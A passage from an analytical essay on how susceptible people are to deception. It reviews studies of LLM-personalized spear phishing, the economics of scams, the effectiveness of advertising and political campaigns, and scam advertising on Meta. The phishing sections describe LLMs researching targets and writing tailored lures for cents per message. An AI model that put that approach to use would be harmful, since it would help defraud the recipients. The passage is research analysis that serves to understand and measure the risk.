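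Ho and colleagues conclude that an attacker with enough time could probably fool a large share of an organisation's employees. Their data support this for clicks. But the number of people who have ever clicked cannot fall, so its rise doesn't show that employees were becoming easier to fool.

### Messages written for one person

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its recipient. It used to take much more effort than generic phishing, because the attacker had to research each person and write to them separately. LLMs can now do both for a few cents a message.

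*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested personalized phishing on 7,741 employees of a German university. Software searched the web for each employee's email address, and LLMs summarized the results and wrote the message. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared similar kinds of email in a smaller experiment and found far higher click rates.

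| Study | Type of email | People | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, written by hand | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| | Generic, written by an LLM | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| | Personalized by LLMs | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| | Personalized by hand | 100 | 24.2% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Ordinary phishing | about 25 | 12% |
| | One email by human experts | about 25 | 54% |
| | Personalized by LLMs | about 25 | 54% |
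| | Personalized by LLMs, checked by a person | about 25 | 56% |

Among employees of the German university who had public information, automatic personalization a little less than doubled the click rate. Of the 547 who received a generic email, 32 clicked, or 5.9%, compared with 10.4% for the personalized emails that arrived. The click rate for all generic emails together was 3.9%, so personalization seems to have nearly tripled it. That comparison is less fair because the generic group also includes every employee with no public information, for whom software could not personalize a message.

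The topics differed as well. The generic emails were a password reset and a staff survey, and the personalized ones were mostly about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations. Given the San Diego results, topic probably made a difference, and its effect can't be separated from that of the personal details in this experiment.

Other features of the experiment probably lowered the click rates. The researchers used small open models that they could run on their own hardware. They trained one of them on invented examples to make its emails well formed, but did not tune the attack to get more clicks. The university had also warned employees about a phishing exercise a week before it began. Czybik and colleagues therefore regard their click rates for automated spear phishing as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

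They also suggest that the emails personalized by hand give an upper bound for better models, which is harder to accept. A senior researcher who knew the field spent five minutes reading about each recipient and two minutes writing. Of the 99 people whose emails arrived, 24 clicked (95% confidence interval roughly 17% to 34%). This is good evidence that a skilled person did better than these small models, but weak evidence of the most that anyone could achieve, because an attacker could spend far longer than seven minutes on a target, and a stronger model might write better than this researcher.

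### Why one experiment found 10% and another 54%

Much of the difference comes from who the participants were. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly through university mailing lists and campus flyers, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. The participants stated their field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. After signing up for such emails, following a link about a research project is fairly reasonable. Employees of the German university were expecting a phishing test, and their employer had told them to delete anything suspicious.

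Students also seem to click often, even without personalization. In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), 1,350 students each received one of three lures, and the click rates were 42%, 45% and 78%. About 92% of the students opened the email, a far higher share than among university employees in the campaigns that Hydari and colleagues analyzed.

The models differed too. Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the strongest models available in 2024, and worked hard on the instructions. Nobody has run both systems on the same people, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the participants.

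The tie between LLMs and human experts is also weaker evidence than it sounds. With about 25 people in each group, the standard errors were around 12 percentage points, so a true difference of 30 points in either direction would fit the results. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, inviting students from any discipline to join a research project. The experiment therefore compared automated personalization with one well-chosen group message, and both worked on about half the recipients. It did not test the LLM against an expert who studied each target, as the German experiment did.

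In both experiments, messages suited to their recipients got several times as many clicks as ordinary phishing, but neither establishes a click rate for people in general.

### Personal details have to fit

More information about a target did not always help the attacker. Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients of LLM-personalized emails into three groups by how much the researchers' software had found about them. People with short and medium-length profiles clicked 12.7% and 12.1% of the time, but those with the longest clicked only 6.3%.

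People with a large public presence clicked on generic emails 5.5% of the time, close to the 6.0% for the other two groups. This comparison includes only 183 people with long profiles, but it suggests that personalization had largely stopped working on them, not that they were more careful. The researchers think the models responded to long profiles by paraphrasing and drifting off topic, which made the emails less specific. Their measurements support this only modestly, since the typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% in a shorter one.

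In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of detail more systematically. They asked 180 working adults in the United States about their jobs, then had GPT-4o write each of them eight phishing emails. The least detailed emails mentioned only the person's workplace. The next level added a name and job title, the one after that added job responsibilities, and the most detailed also mentioned a colleague and a shared project. Participants knew that all the emails were simulated phishing and said what they would do with each one.

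The share who said they would open the link was 31.9% at the lowest level, 36.4% and 36.3% at the middle two, and 43.0% at the highest. Only the highest level clearly differed from the lowest. Participants were judging labelled examples in a survey, so these percentages don't indicate how often they would click at work. The differences between levels are more informative, since every participant saw all four.

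Participants' comments help explain why the gains were uneven. They mentioned personal details 329 times, and a third of those mentions were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One email asked a participant to bring lesson plans, which that person never used. Other emails failed because the request would normally have come by phone or through the company's messaging system. A wrong detail can make an email less convincing than no detail at all, because the recipient can check it against what they know.

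How the model used a detail may have mattered as much as whether it had one. At the highest level, 300 of the 358 emails were written as if from a named person who mentioned the participant's colleague, and people said they would click on 47.3% of those 300. The rate for the other 58 works out to only about 21%, although the model had the same amount of information for them. The model chose the supposed sender itself, so those 58 may have been less convincing for other reasons. Still, the pattern fits the comments, and it would explain how a long profile could fail to help an attacker.

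### How success grows with effort

At low levels of effort, click rates clearly rise as attackers do more. Testing several lures and keeping the best can more than double click rates, and automatic personalization can nearly double them. Seven minutes of a specialist's work produced about four times the click rate of generic emails sent to similar people. This supports the claim that everyday experience understates how often people can be fooled.

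More effort by the attacker does not reliably produce more clicks. A stock template about vacation policy got clicks from 31% of hospital employees, while emails that an expert wrote individually got clicks from 24% of recipients at a university. The two workplaces are not directly comparable, but the result makes it unlikely that personal research is the main limit on an attacker's success. Effort seems to help when it makes the message more like something the recipient expects and cares about. Extra facts may not do this, and sometimes they make it harder.

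No experiment has found the highest click rate that a single phishing message can achieve. Finding it would require sending comparable people increasingly strong attacks, with the best lures, accurate personal details and current AI models, until further effort stopped raising the rate. Most of these studies compared only two or three levels of effort, and even the strongest attack in each took fairly little. The effect of repeated attempts is better understood. They catch more people in total, but each new attempt adds fewer, because some employees are consistently harder to fool than others.

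Click rates also measure only the first stage of a fraud. Fewer people submit a password than click, which is consistent with the vigilance explanation, but an experiment that stops at the click cannot show whether a better attack would narrow that gap.

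## Why most attackers spend little on each target

Most scams that people encounter appear to get less than the seven minutes of work that a specialist put into each email at the German university, mainly because that work costs money and most targets would not bring in enough to cover it. Crude scams are therefore better evidence of what is profitable than of how much pressure human judgment can withstand.

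### The break-even rule

Someone who attacks for money has to earn more than the attack costs. If an attempt costs $C$, succeeds with probability $p$ and brings in $V$ when it succeeds, it pays on average only when

$$pV>C.$$

An attacker's few successes have to pay for all the failures. If a success brings in $1,000, a tailored approach that takes $10 of work has to succeed more than 1% of the time to make a profit, while a mass email that costs a hundredth of a cent has to succeed just over once in ten million attempts. The cost includes finding the target and turning a stolen password into cash.

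Cormac Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) calls an attack scalable when its cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. Mass phishing is scalable because doubling the list of recipients adds little to the cost. Attacks that need work on each target reach far fewer people. Herley points out that even if there were two million online criminals, two billion internet users would outnumber them a thousand to one, so most people cannot have a persistent attacker of their own.

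Herley's earlier paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that a targeted attacker has to make up for this small reach by choosing people worth more than average. That works only if a few people are worth a great deal, most are worth little, and the attacker can tell which are which. Capable attackers should therefore concentrate on people such as senior executives and leave almost everyone else alone.

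Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate from the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is involved in 66% of data breaches. That would mean at least 1,900 times as many breaches per email as other phishing. Tailoring doesn't account for all of this difference, because spear phishers also choose accounts that are worth breaking into, and spam filters stop much of the mass phishing before anyone reads it.

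### Why an implausible story can pay

In an advance-fee scam, a stranger offers a share of a hidden fortune and then asks for money to release it. On one website that catalogues such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) argues that the implausible story helps the scammer, even though many people already associate Nigeria with scams.

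Sending scam emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence that the scammer has to keep up. Most people who reply to a believable email would become suspicious before they paid. An absurd email puts those people off at the start, and the few people who still reply are much more likely to pay.

Suppose a scammer sends a million emails, spends $20 of labour on each person who replies and gets $2,000 from each person who pays. With invented but reasonable response rates, the two kinds of story might compare as follows:

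| | Plausible story | Implausible story |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 10,000 | 500 |
| People who pay | 60 | 30 |
| Income | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of labour | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit or loss | $80,000 loss | $50,000 profit |

The scammer breaks even when 1% of the people who reply end up paying. Only 0.6% of them pay when the story is plausible, so the scammer loses money. An implausible story raises the rate to 6%, which makes the scam profitable even though it finds half as many victims.

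Herley's paper does not test its explanation by sending both kinds of email. The catalogue is also a biased sample, because people submit the emails they recognise as scams. Scammers may copy wording that has worked before without knowing why it works. The romance-baiting groups drop doubtful targets to save labour, which is firmer evidence that the labour of conversation affects whom scammers pursue.

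### Vulnerable people whom nobody attacks

Herley generalises the argument by treating the attacker as someone who must sort people into two classes. Let $d$ be the share of the population who would pay if attacked. The attacker reaches a share $t$ of these people and also wastes effort on a share $f$ of everyone else. If each payer brings a net gain of $G$ and each wasted attempt loses $C$, the average profit per member of the population is

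$$d\,t\,G-(1-d)\,f\,C.$$

An attacker who becomes less selective raises both $t$ and $f$. The most profitable stopping point comes when the next few payers are only just worth the wasted attempts that come with them:

$$\frac{dt}{df}=\frac{1-d}{d}\cdot\frac{C}{G}.$$

In this equation, $dt/df$ is the rate at which $t$ rises with $f$. When payers are rare, the right-hand side is large, so the attacker has to be very selective.

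In one of Herley's examples, a successful attack gains nine times what a failed one costs, and the attacker can rank a random payer above a random non-payer 90% of the time. If 10% of people would pay, the best strategy is to attack about 25% of the population, which reaches 82% of the payers. If only 1% would pay, it is to attack 1.6% of the population, which reaches 34% of them. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore reduces the number of actual victims about 24-fold.

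Many people take poor precautions online, yet most seem to get through each year unharmed. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Herley, explains this with similar reasoning. The paper's example is a bank account that an attacker could open by knowing the name of the owner's dog. A few such accounts exist, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. An attacker who targets a crowd has to pay for the whole search, including the people on whom it fails, so careless people often escape because they are hard to pick out.

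Herley describes an extreme case of this reasoning under the heading "Everybody vulnerable, almost nobody attacked". If 10,000 different scams each worked on a different one in 10,000 people, everyone would fall for one of them. But if a success gains 20 times what a failure costs, and attackers are as good at ranking people as before, an attacker who maximizes profit finds only about 0.6% of the people vulnerable to each scam.

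Attackers with limited savings have to be even more cautious. Suppose each attempt costs $20 and succeeds one time in 1,000. Even if a success brings in enough to make this profitable on average, the attacker has a 37% chance of failing in all of the first 1,000 attempts. They would then have lost $20,000 without knowing whether the plan was bad or they were just unlucky. Herley also notes that beginners struggle to learn to recognise rare victims, because this takes many examples of victims, which they can't collect without already being able to recognise them.

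This affects how to read the error rate under attack, $e(B)$. A fraudster does not look for the budget at which people finally give way. For a success worth $V$, the aim is to choose the $B$ that maximises

$$V\,e(B)-B,$$

and that means stopping when the next dollar of effort would bring in less than a dollar. Suppose another $10 of work on each target would double the success rate from 1% to 2%. If a success is worth $500, the extra work earns only $5 per target, so the fraudster leaves it undone. Outsiders see people resisting 99% of the time and never learn how easily that figure would have dropped.

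The economics support the premise that capable attackers rarely put effort into attacking ordinary people. But people's vigilance may be part of the reason, since extra effort gains attackers little against those who resist well.

### What automation does to the cost

Herley classed spear phishing as unscalable in 2016 because somebody had to research each target, so the work grew with the number of targets. It is still unscalable in that sense when software does the research, since twice as many recipients need about twice as much computing, but that computing is cheap.

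Czybik and colleagues generated 4,010 personalized emails for about $120, or $0.03 each. That covers $20 for web searches and about $100 to rent a graphics processor for 50 hours. They also give a budget, without a breakdown, of $150 for the 3,310 people in their main test, or about $0.045 each. At a click rate of 10%, that works out to $0.30 per click on the first figure and $0.45 on the second.

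The cost of a handwritten message depends on what the writer's time is worth. A price of $10 for seven minutes' work is about $86 an hour, a specialist's rate. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, the journal version of their experiment, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues instead use average hourly earnings of $34.55 in the United States and $2.25 worldwide. The table applies all three hourly rates to the click rates from the German university.

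| Message | Cost per message | Click rate | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by LLMs | $0.03 | 10.0% | $0.30 |
| Handwritten, at $10 a message | $10.00 | 24.2% | $41 |
| Handwritten, at the US wage | $4.03 | 24.2% | $17 |
| Handwritten, at the world wage | $0.26 | 24.2% | $1.08 |

A click from a handwritten message costs about 140 times as much if the writer is paid the specialist's rate, but less than four times as much if the writer earns the world average wage. This helps explain why criminal groups with very cheap labour have been slow to replace it.

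For an attacker who can already automate, writing by hand adds about 14 clicks per 100 messages. If each message takes $10 of work, each extra click costs roughly $70, while Heiding and colleagues' middle assumptions make a click worth about $3.20. Automation therefore gives attackers a strong reason to send moderately tailored messages to everyone, but no new reason to pay for a specialist's best work on an ordinary person.

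In Herley's model, if the cost of an attempt falls by 99%, the most profitable strategy for the 10,000 scams finds about 51% of the population instead of 0.6%. But the attacker would have to try each scam on nearly 4% of people, so the average person would face around 360 attempts. The model leaves out how those attempts would affect filters and people's willingness to trust the next one.

Automating the conversation would also remove the scammer's reason for telling an absurd story. In the advance-fee example, a plausible email becomes more profitable than an absurd one once a reply costs less than about $6.30 to handle. If Herley is right about why these scams are crude, they should become more believable as LLMs take over the correspondence, even if recipients are no easier to fool.

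### The estimate of fifty times more profit

Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation raises the profit from phishing by up to 50 times in large campaigns. They calculate profit per hour as

$$\frac{m\,p\,q-c}{h},$$

where $m$ is the money from a successful fraud, $p$ the chance of a click, $q$ the chance that a click leads to payment, $c$ the cost of the attempt, including the attacker's time, and $h$ the hours spent on each target.

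At the world average wage and the model's middle value of $q$, human experts make a profit of $1.20 an hour and full automation makes $98, about 82 times as much. At the highest value of $q$, the profits are $9.40 and $342, a ratio of about 36. The experts lose money in every other case. Most of automation's advantage comes from speed, since in the model the automated system spends one minute on each target and the expert spends 30. At the highest $q$, the automated system's profit per target is only about a fifth higher.

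Several of the inputs are rough. The $136 payoff is an industry estimate. No credible figure existed for how often a phishing click leads to money, so the researchers used sales rates from legitimate marketing, with a median of 2.35% and a range from 0.6% to 7.9%. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which they acknowledge probably makes phishing look more profitable than it is.

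A more serious problem with the comparison with experts is that the model counts 30 minutes of work for each recipient, although the experts sent all 24 people the same email. Dividing the half hour among them gives 75 seconds each. On the middle assumption, the experts would then earn about $80 an hour, close to the automated system's $98. Heiding and colleagues reply in effect that a single message would not suit a larger and more varied audience. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

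The result also depends heavily on the 54% click rate among Heiding and colleagues' volunteers. They estimate that building the system takes 260 hours and costs $16,120. An attacker would need 9,878 targets to recover this under the middle assumption, or about 69,000 with the 10% click rate from the German university. With the lowest value of $q$, the attacker would lose a little on each target and never break even. Automation clearly makes personal messages cheaper, but nobody yet knows how much it raises a criminal's profits.

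### Are attacks rising as costs fall?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency said AI was making attackers faster and more persistent while reducing their costs. It attributed the lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap, capable open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

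This is what the break-even rule predicts when $C$ falls. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) had reported that companies were finding far more software flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used them. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. The November rise shows that criminals respond to lower costs, but because it was in attacks on computer systems, it is only indirect evidence about scams that deceive people.

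The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its 2025 data. PPC Land put the losses at $893 million, about 4% of all losses reported to the bureau that year. The figure can't show a trend because there is no earlier count to compare it with, and it leaves out frauds in which the victim never noticed the AI. Nobody has worked out how much of that year's rise in total losses came from AI.

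### Getting paid, and other limits

Cheap messages do not help an attacker who cannot collect the money. Herley argues that stealing bank passwords is easier than using them, because banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore recruit "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in an irreversible form. A mule is useful only once or twice before transfers start to bounce, so the supply of mules limits how much money thieves can collect. If thieves used automation to steal ten times as many passwords, their income might hardly change.

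This limit applies less to frauds in which victims send the money themselves, particularly in cryptocurrency, where transfers are generally irreversible. Herley cites an estimate that a network responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million. People reported losing billions to investment fraud in 2025, and although victims' losses are not the same as criminals' earnings, the gap suggests that criminals who win a victim's trust have found much better ways to get paid.

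Law and reputation mostly restrain people whom a victim could find again. A dishonest builder or financial adviser may lose a licence and future customers. By contrast, Herley treats internet attackers' risk of arrest as negligible and their costs as the main restraint. Reputation still restrains these attackers somewhat, because spam filters start blocking web domains that send too many suspicious messages. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of replacing those domains at about one cent per email.

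Filters could become a larger obstacle. The German university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails in Czybik and colleagues' test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 353 of 363 phishing emails in Heiding and colleagues' test and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. However, 18 legitimate emails are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 15%, and nobody had written the phishing emails to evade that model. Screening cost $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails, so if one in 1,000 is malicious, the defender spends at least $3 for every personalized message that cost the attacker a few cents.

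Competition also reduces what each attacker can earn, because criminals who pursue the same victims leave fewer for one another. In one of Herley's examples, a tenfold drop in the density of victims cuts the number an attacker can profitably find by a factor of 45. Heiding and colleagues accept that the large profits in their model may not last once people and organisations adapt.

These limits work less well against attackers who want something other than money. In 2016, hackers used a spear-phishing email to get into the account of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Heiding and colleagues leave such attacks out of their model because they cannot put a monetary value on the gain. A government that wants one person's emails may be willing to spend hundreds of hours of skilled work to get them.

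## Advertising and election campaigns: heavy spending, small average effects

Advertisers spend far more than most of the fraudsters in Herley's models could afford. A large company can pay specialists to write a message, test it, and show it to nearly everyone in a country for years. If skilled, well-funted optimizers could easily overcome people's judgment, advertisements should have large effects on what people buy and how they vote. In the best field studies the average effects are small, which makes advertising the hardest case for the argument to explain.

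### How an advertising system optimizes

Online platforms automate much of the work of finding out what people respond to. On Facebook, an advertiser writes the text of an ad, can ask an LLM for other versions, and picks up to five to run. Software from Facebook's owner, Meta, then favours the versions that perform best. It also chooses the audience, using people's past behaviour to predict what will interest them. Advertisers compete for ad space in an automatic auction.

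Clicks can also train the model that writes the advertisements. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they did this at Meta. They collected past advertisements in which only the text had varied, and noted which version in each pair got the higher click rate. From these pairs they trained a second model to score any new text. They then adjusted the writing model to get the highest average value of

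$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)-\alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y),$$

where $x$ is the advertiser's text, $y$ the model's new version and $r$ the predicted score. The KL term measures how far the adjusted model $\pi$ has drifted from the original $\pi_0$. The last term penalises long texts, because the model otherwise wrote too much. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set the size of the two penalties.

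In a ten-week trial in 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either this model or one that had only learned to imitate good advertisements. Advertisers with the click-trained model got 6.7% more clicks per view, which would raise a click rate of 3.0% to about 3.2%. The model was small even for its time, so a current one might gain more. But the improvement is far smaller than the 17-fold difference between the best and worst phishing lures at UC San Diego Health. This may be partly because an advertiser has to describe the product on sale, while a phisher can choose any story.

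Most advertisers ultimately want purchases, but purchases are too rare to give a clear training signal. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained their system on clicks, so it got better at attracting clicks, which only partly track purchases.

### Television and search advertising

Firms tend to advertise where and when they expect to sell, so a simple comparison of sales with advertising exaggerates its effect. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, addressed this problem for 288 brands of packaged goods in the United States, where firms spent $66 billion on television advertising in 2019. Firms buy as much as 80% of this advertising well in advance, often in bulk, so the exact week and place in which an advertisement runs are partly accidental. The researchers compared sales in the same shops when more or less advertising than usual had run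 locally, after allowing for prices, seasons and national trends.

They report the results as elasticities, the percentage change in present and future sales that follows from 1% more advertising. The median was 0.014 and the mean 0.023. Two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the median brand, doubling all its advertising would raise sales by roughly

$$2^{0.014}-1\approx 1\%.$$

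For more than 80% of the brands, a typical week of advertising earned less than it cost. The whole schedule did somewhat better, but it paid for itself at only about a third of brands. That difference would be expected if each extra advertisement adds less than the one before. The main statistical model assumes such diminishing returns, but a more flexible version gave similar elasticities.

The study measured the effect of increasing the amount of advertising for established brands that most shoppers already knew. Shapiro and colleagues leave open whether different messages or more precise targeting would be profitable.

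Search advertising reaches people while they are looking for something, but it can still have little effect. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, ran experiments at eBay. When eBay stopped paying for links above the search results for its own name, nearly all the visitors arrived through the free links instead. eBay then switched off its other search advertisements in some regions of the United States and kept them running elsewhere. These advertisements brought in some new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers who would have bought anyway, and eBay lost money on average.

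eBay is unusually famous, and its result does not hold for every company. Goette, Coviello and Gneezy, in *A Large-Scale Field Experiment to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising*, ran a similar test at Edmunds.com, a car-shopping website. More than half of the paid traffic disappeared when the advertisements stopped. That is a large effect on where people went, though it doesn't tell us whether they chose a worse site or bought a worse car.

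### Why advertisers often cannot tell what works

An optimizer has to find out which of its attempts succeeded, and advertisers are surprisingly bad at this. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 online experiments covering $2.8 million of ad spending by large US retailers and financial firms. A typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person. If half of each sale is profit, the retailer needs an extra 35 cents of sales per person to earn a 25% return.

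That would be a 5% increase, since people spent an average of $7 with the retailer during the campaign. But most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot, so the standard deviation was $75. With $N$ people who see the advertisement and $N$ who don't, the expected difference between the groups, measured in standard errors, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{2}}\cdot\frac{0.35}{75}.$$

With 100,000 people in each group, this comes to 1.04, and the retailer would miss a profitable campaign about three times in four. With a million in each group it is 3.3, which is usually enough to detect one. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), reports a median confidence interval for the return on a campaign that was more than 100 percentage points wide. An interval that wide can't distinguish a campaign that lost almost half its cost from one that made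 a profit of almost half its cost.

This weakens advertising as a counterexample. Companies that can't measure an ad's effect on sales can't reliably keep the ads that work, however much they spend. Lewis and Rao also found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spent vastly different amounts, which suggests that the market does little to correct mistakes. But poor measurement explains small effects on sales better than small effects on clicks. Platforms count clicks almost perfectly, and Meta's model still gained only 6.7%.

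### Campaigning close to an election

Political campaigns have a clear goal, professional staff and a strong motive to win. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on whether advertisements, letters, phone calls and home visits changed which candidate people supported, and found an average effect of about zero. They found a similar average in nine studies of their own with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers to people's homes.

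The combined results of the earlier experiments differ with the kind of vote and the timing:

| Type of vote and timing | Average effect (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
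| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Close to a general election, the best estimate is that campaign contact persuades about one voter in 800. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by then voters know each candidate's party and have heard arguments from both sides. Campaigns seem to be more effective in ballot measures and primaries, where voters can't use party labels to choose, although the confidence interval for primaries includes zero.

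If this explanation is right, much of voters' resistance comes from their surroundings, because they hear from the other side whether or not they look for it. The operators of a long con keep other people's advice away from the victim. The election results are therefore weak evidence of how a person would judge a stranger who controls most of what that person hears.

Better feedback also made campaigning more effective by showing campaigners whom to visit. Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find out which voters responded to a visit, then concentrated on similar people. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than its usual targeting would have, according to Kalla and Broockman's *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017). This method is expensive and works only in some elections, but the gain is far larger than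 the average effect of campaign contact.

In a newer and much larger experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed all political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election (*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, 2026). The study covered 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Without the removal, the average Facebook user would have seen 23 political advertisements a week. Removing them had no detectable effect on people's votes, turnout, donations, political knowledge or opinion of the candidates. Removing only the advertisements targeted using the campaigns' own data, such as lists of supporters, also had no detectable effect.

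However, most of the presidential advertisements went to the party's supporters, and 46% asked for donations while only 26% tried to persuade, so the experiment was a weak test of how well campaigns could change opponents' minds. Allcott and colleagues also could not rule out that the advertisements paid for themselves through an effect too small to detect. At the top of the plausible range, $1,000 of advertising would have brought in about $2,200 in donations.

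### Cases where presentation mattered more

*What's Advertising Content Worth?* (Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues, 2010) provides some of the clearest evidence that presentation alone can change a costly decision. A South African lender mailed loan offers to about 53,000 former customers, randomly varying both the interest rate and the design of the letter. Showing fewer example loans, or adding a photograph of an attractive woman, raised demand about as much as cutting the interest rate by a quarter.

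The effect equals that of a large cut in the interest rate, but it changed few people's decisions. About 8.5% of recipients applied, and a rate cut of that size raised the figure by less than one percentage point. The researchers also found it hard to predict which features would matter, which favours a sender who can test many designs. Demand rose when customers had longer to decide, the opposite of what Stajano and Wilson's time principle would suggest for a swindler.

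Researchers disagree about whether matching an advertisement to someone's personality works. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers used the pages people had liked to estimate how extraverted or open to new experience those people were. Advertisements that suited the audience's personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than ones that did not.

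Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that Matz and colleagues had not randomly assigned individuals to advertisements. Facebook's software chose who in each target group saw each ad, and it looked separately for people likely to respond to each one. An ad could therefore have done better because it reached a more receptive audience. Matz and colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their findings. The objection seems strong enough to leave the size of the effect in doubt, and few people bought anything. One of the campaigns reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases, or roughly one for every 8,000 people. The dispute hardly matters to a swindler, who profits whether the extra money comes from a better-chosen audience or a more persuasive message.

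### What an advertising effect measures

Advertisements can change behaviour by informing, persuading or exploiting people. A shop informs people when it tells them it has opened nearby. It persuades them when it makes a familiar product more appealing without misleading anyone. It exploits them when it relies on a false belief, or on a weakness they would not want to act on if they noticed it. The new customers who found eBay through a search advertisement probably learned something useful. The photograph on the loan letter gave customers no information about the loan, and whether it persuaded or exploited them depends on whether they would object to its influence if they noticed it.

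Field studies measure the difference in sales or votes between people who saw an advertisement and similar people who did not. This difference isn't an error rate, because some of the extra buyers may have made a good decision, and many purchases that the advertisement did not cause may have been mistakes.

Small average effects limit how many people an advertisement can exploit, but not how much each of them loses. If an advertisement adds one purchase per 1,000 viewers and puts nobody off, it can't have tricked more than one viewer in 1,000 into buying. The limit fails when an advertisement attracts some people and repels others, because the two groups partly cancel out in the total.

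### A small average can hide large losses

Suppose a million people see an advertisement for a fake investment. A thousand of them are susceptible, perhaps because they are in debt or have never invested before, and each has a 5% chance of falling for it. Everyone else ignores it. About 50 people lose, say, $20,000 each.

Across all viewers, the success rate is 0.005% and the average loss is $1. A survey of 5,000 viewers would most likely find no victims. But the campaign cost $5,000, at half a cent per view, and took $1 million from its victims.

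The swindler can defraud many more people without improving the advertisement. If the platform's software uses early clicks to find an audience in which susceptible people are ten times as common, the next million viewers will include 10,000 of them, and about 500 will lose money. Nobody's judgment has become worse, and the average success rate is still only 0.05%.

Herley argued that many careless people escape harm because finding them would cost attackers too much. Advertising software makes finding them cheap. Small average effects are therefore good evidence that most people resist most advertisements, but weak evidence that the most vulnerable people are safe from an optimizer that can find them.

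### Scam advertisements on social media

Scammers also use these advertising systems. A November 2025 Reuters investigation, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, drew on Meta's internal documents. Late in 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year.

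Meta banned advertisers only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more in the ad auction to discourage them. According to the documents, users who clicked on scam advertisements were likely to see more of them, because the software delivers advertisements based on people's interests. This is the kind of targeting in the example above, and it can happen without anyone at Meta intending it.

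Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective view and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He did not give a corrected figure. Stone said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. He also said that charging suspected scam advertisers more had reduced scam reports and slightly lowered Meta's revenue.

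A rough calculation from Meta's estimates suggests that such advertisements can cover their cost even if they rarely work. Fifteen billion views a day is about 5.5 trillion a year, so $7 billion in revenue comes to about 0.13 cents per view. An advertiser who makes $100 from each victim would cover the cost of the advertising with one victim in about 78,000 views.

With more than three billion people using Meta's platforms each day, the average user would see four or five of these advertisements daily, or well over a thousand a year. Attempts at fraud are therefore common, contrary to one reading of the argument's fourth step. Most people evidently avoid nearly all of them. But many users scroll by without reading, and each view costs the advertiser almost nothing, so this is evidence that people resist many weak attacks.

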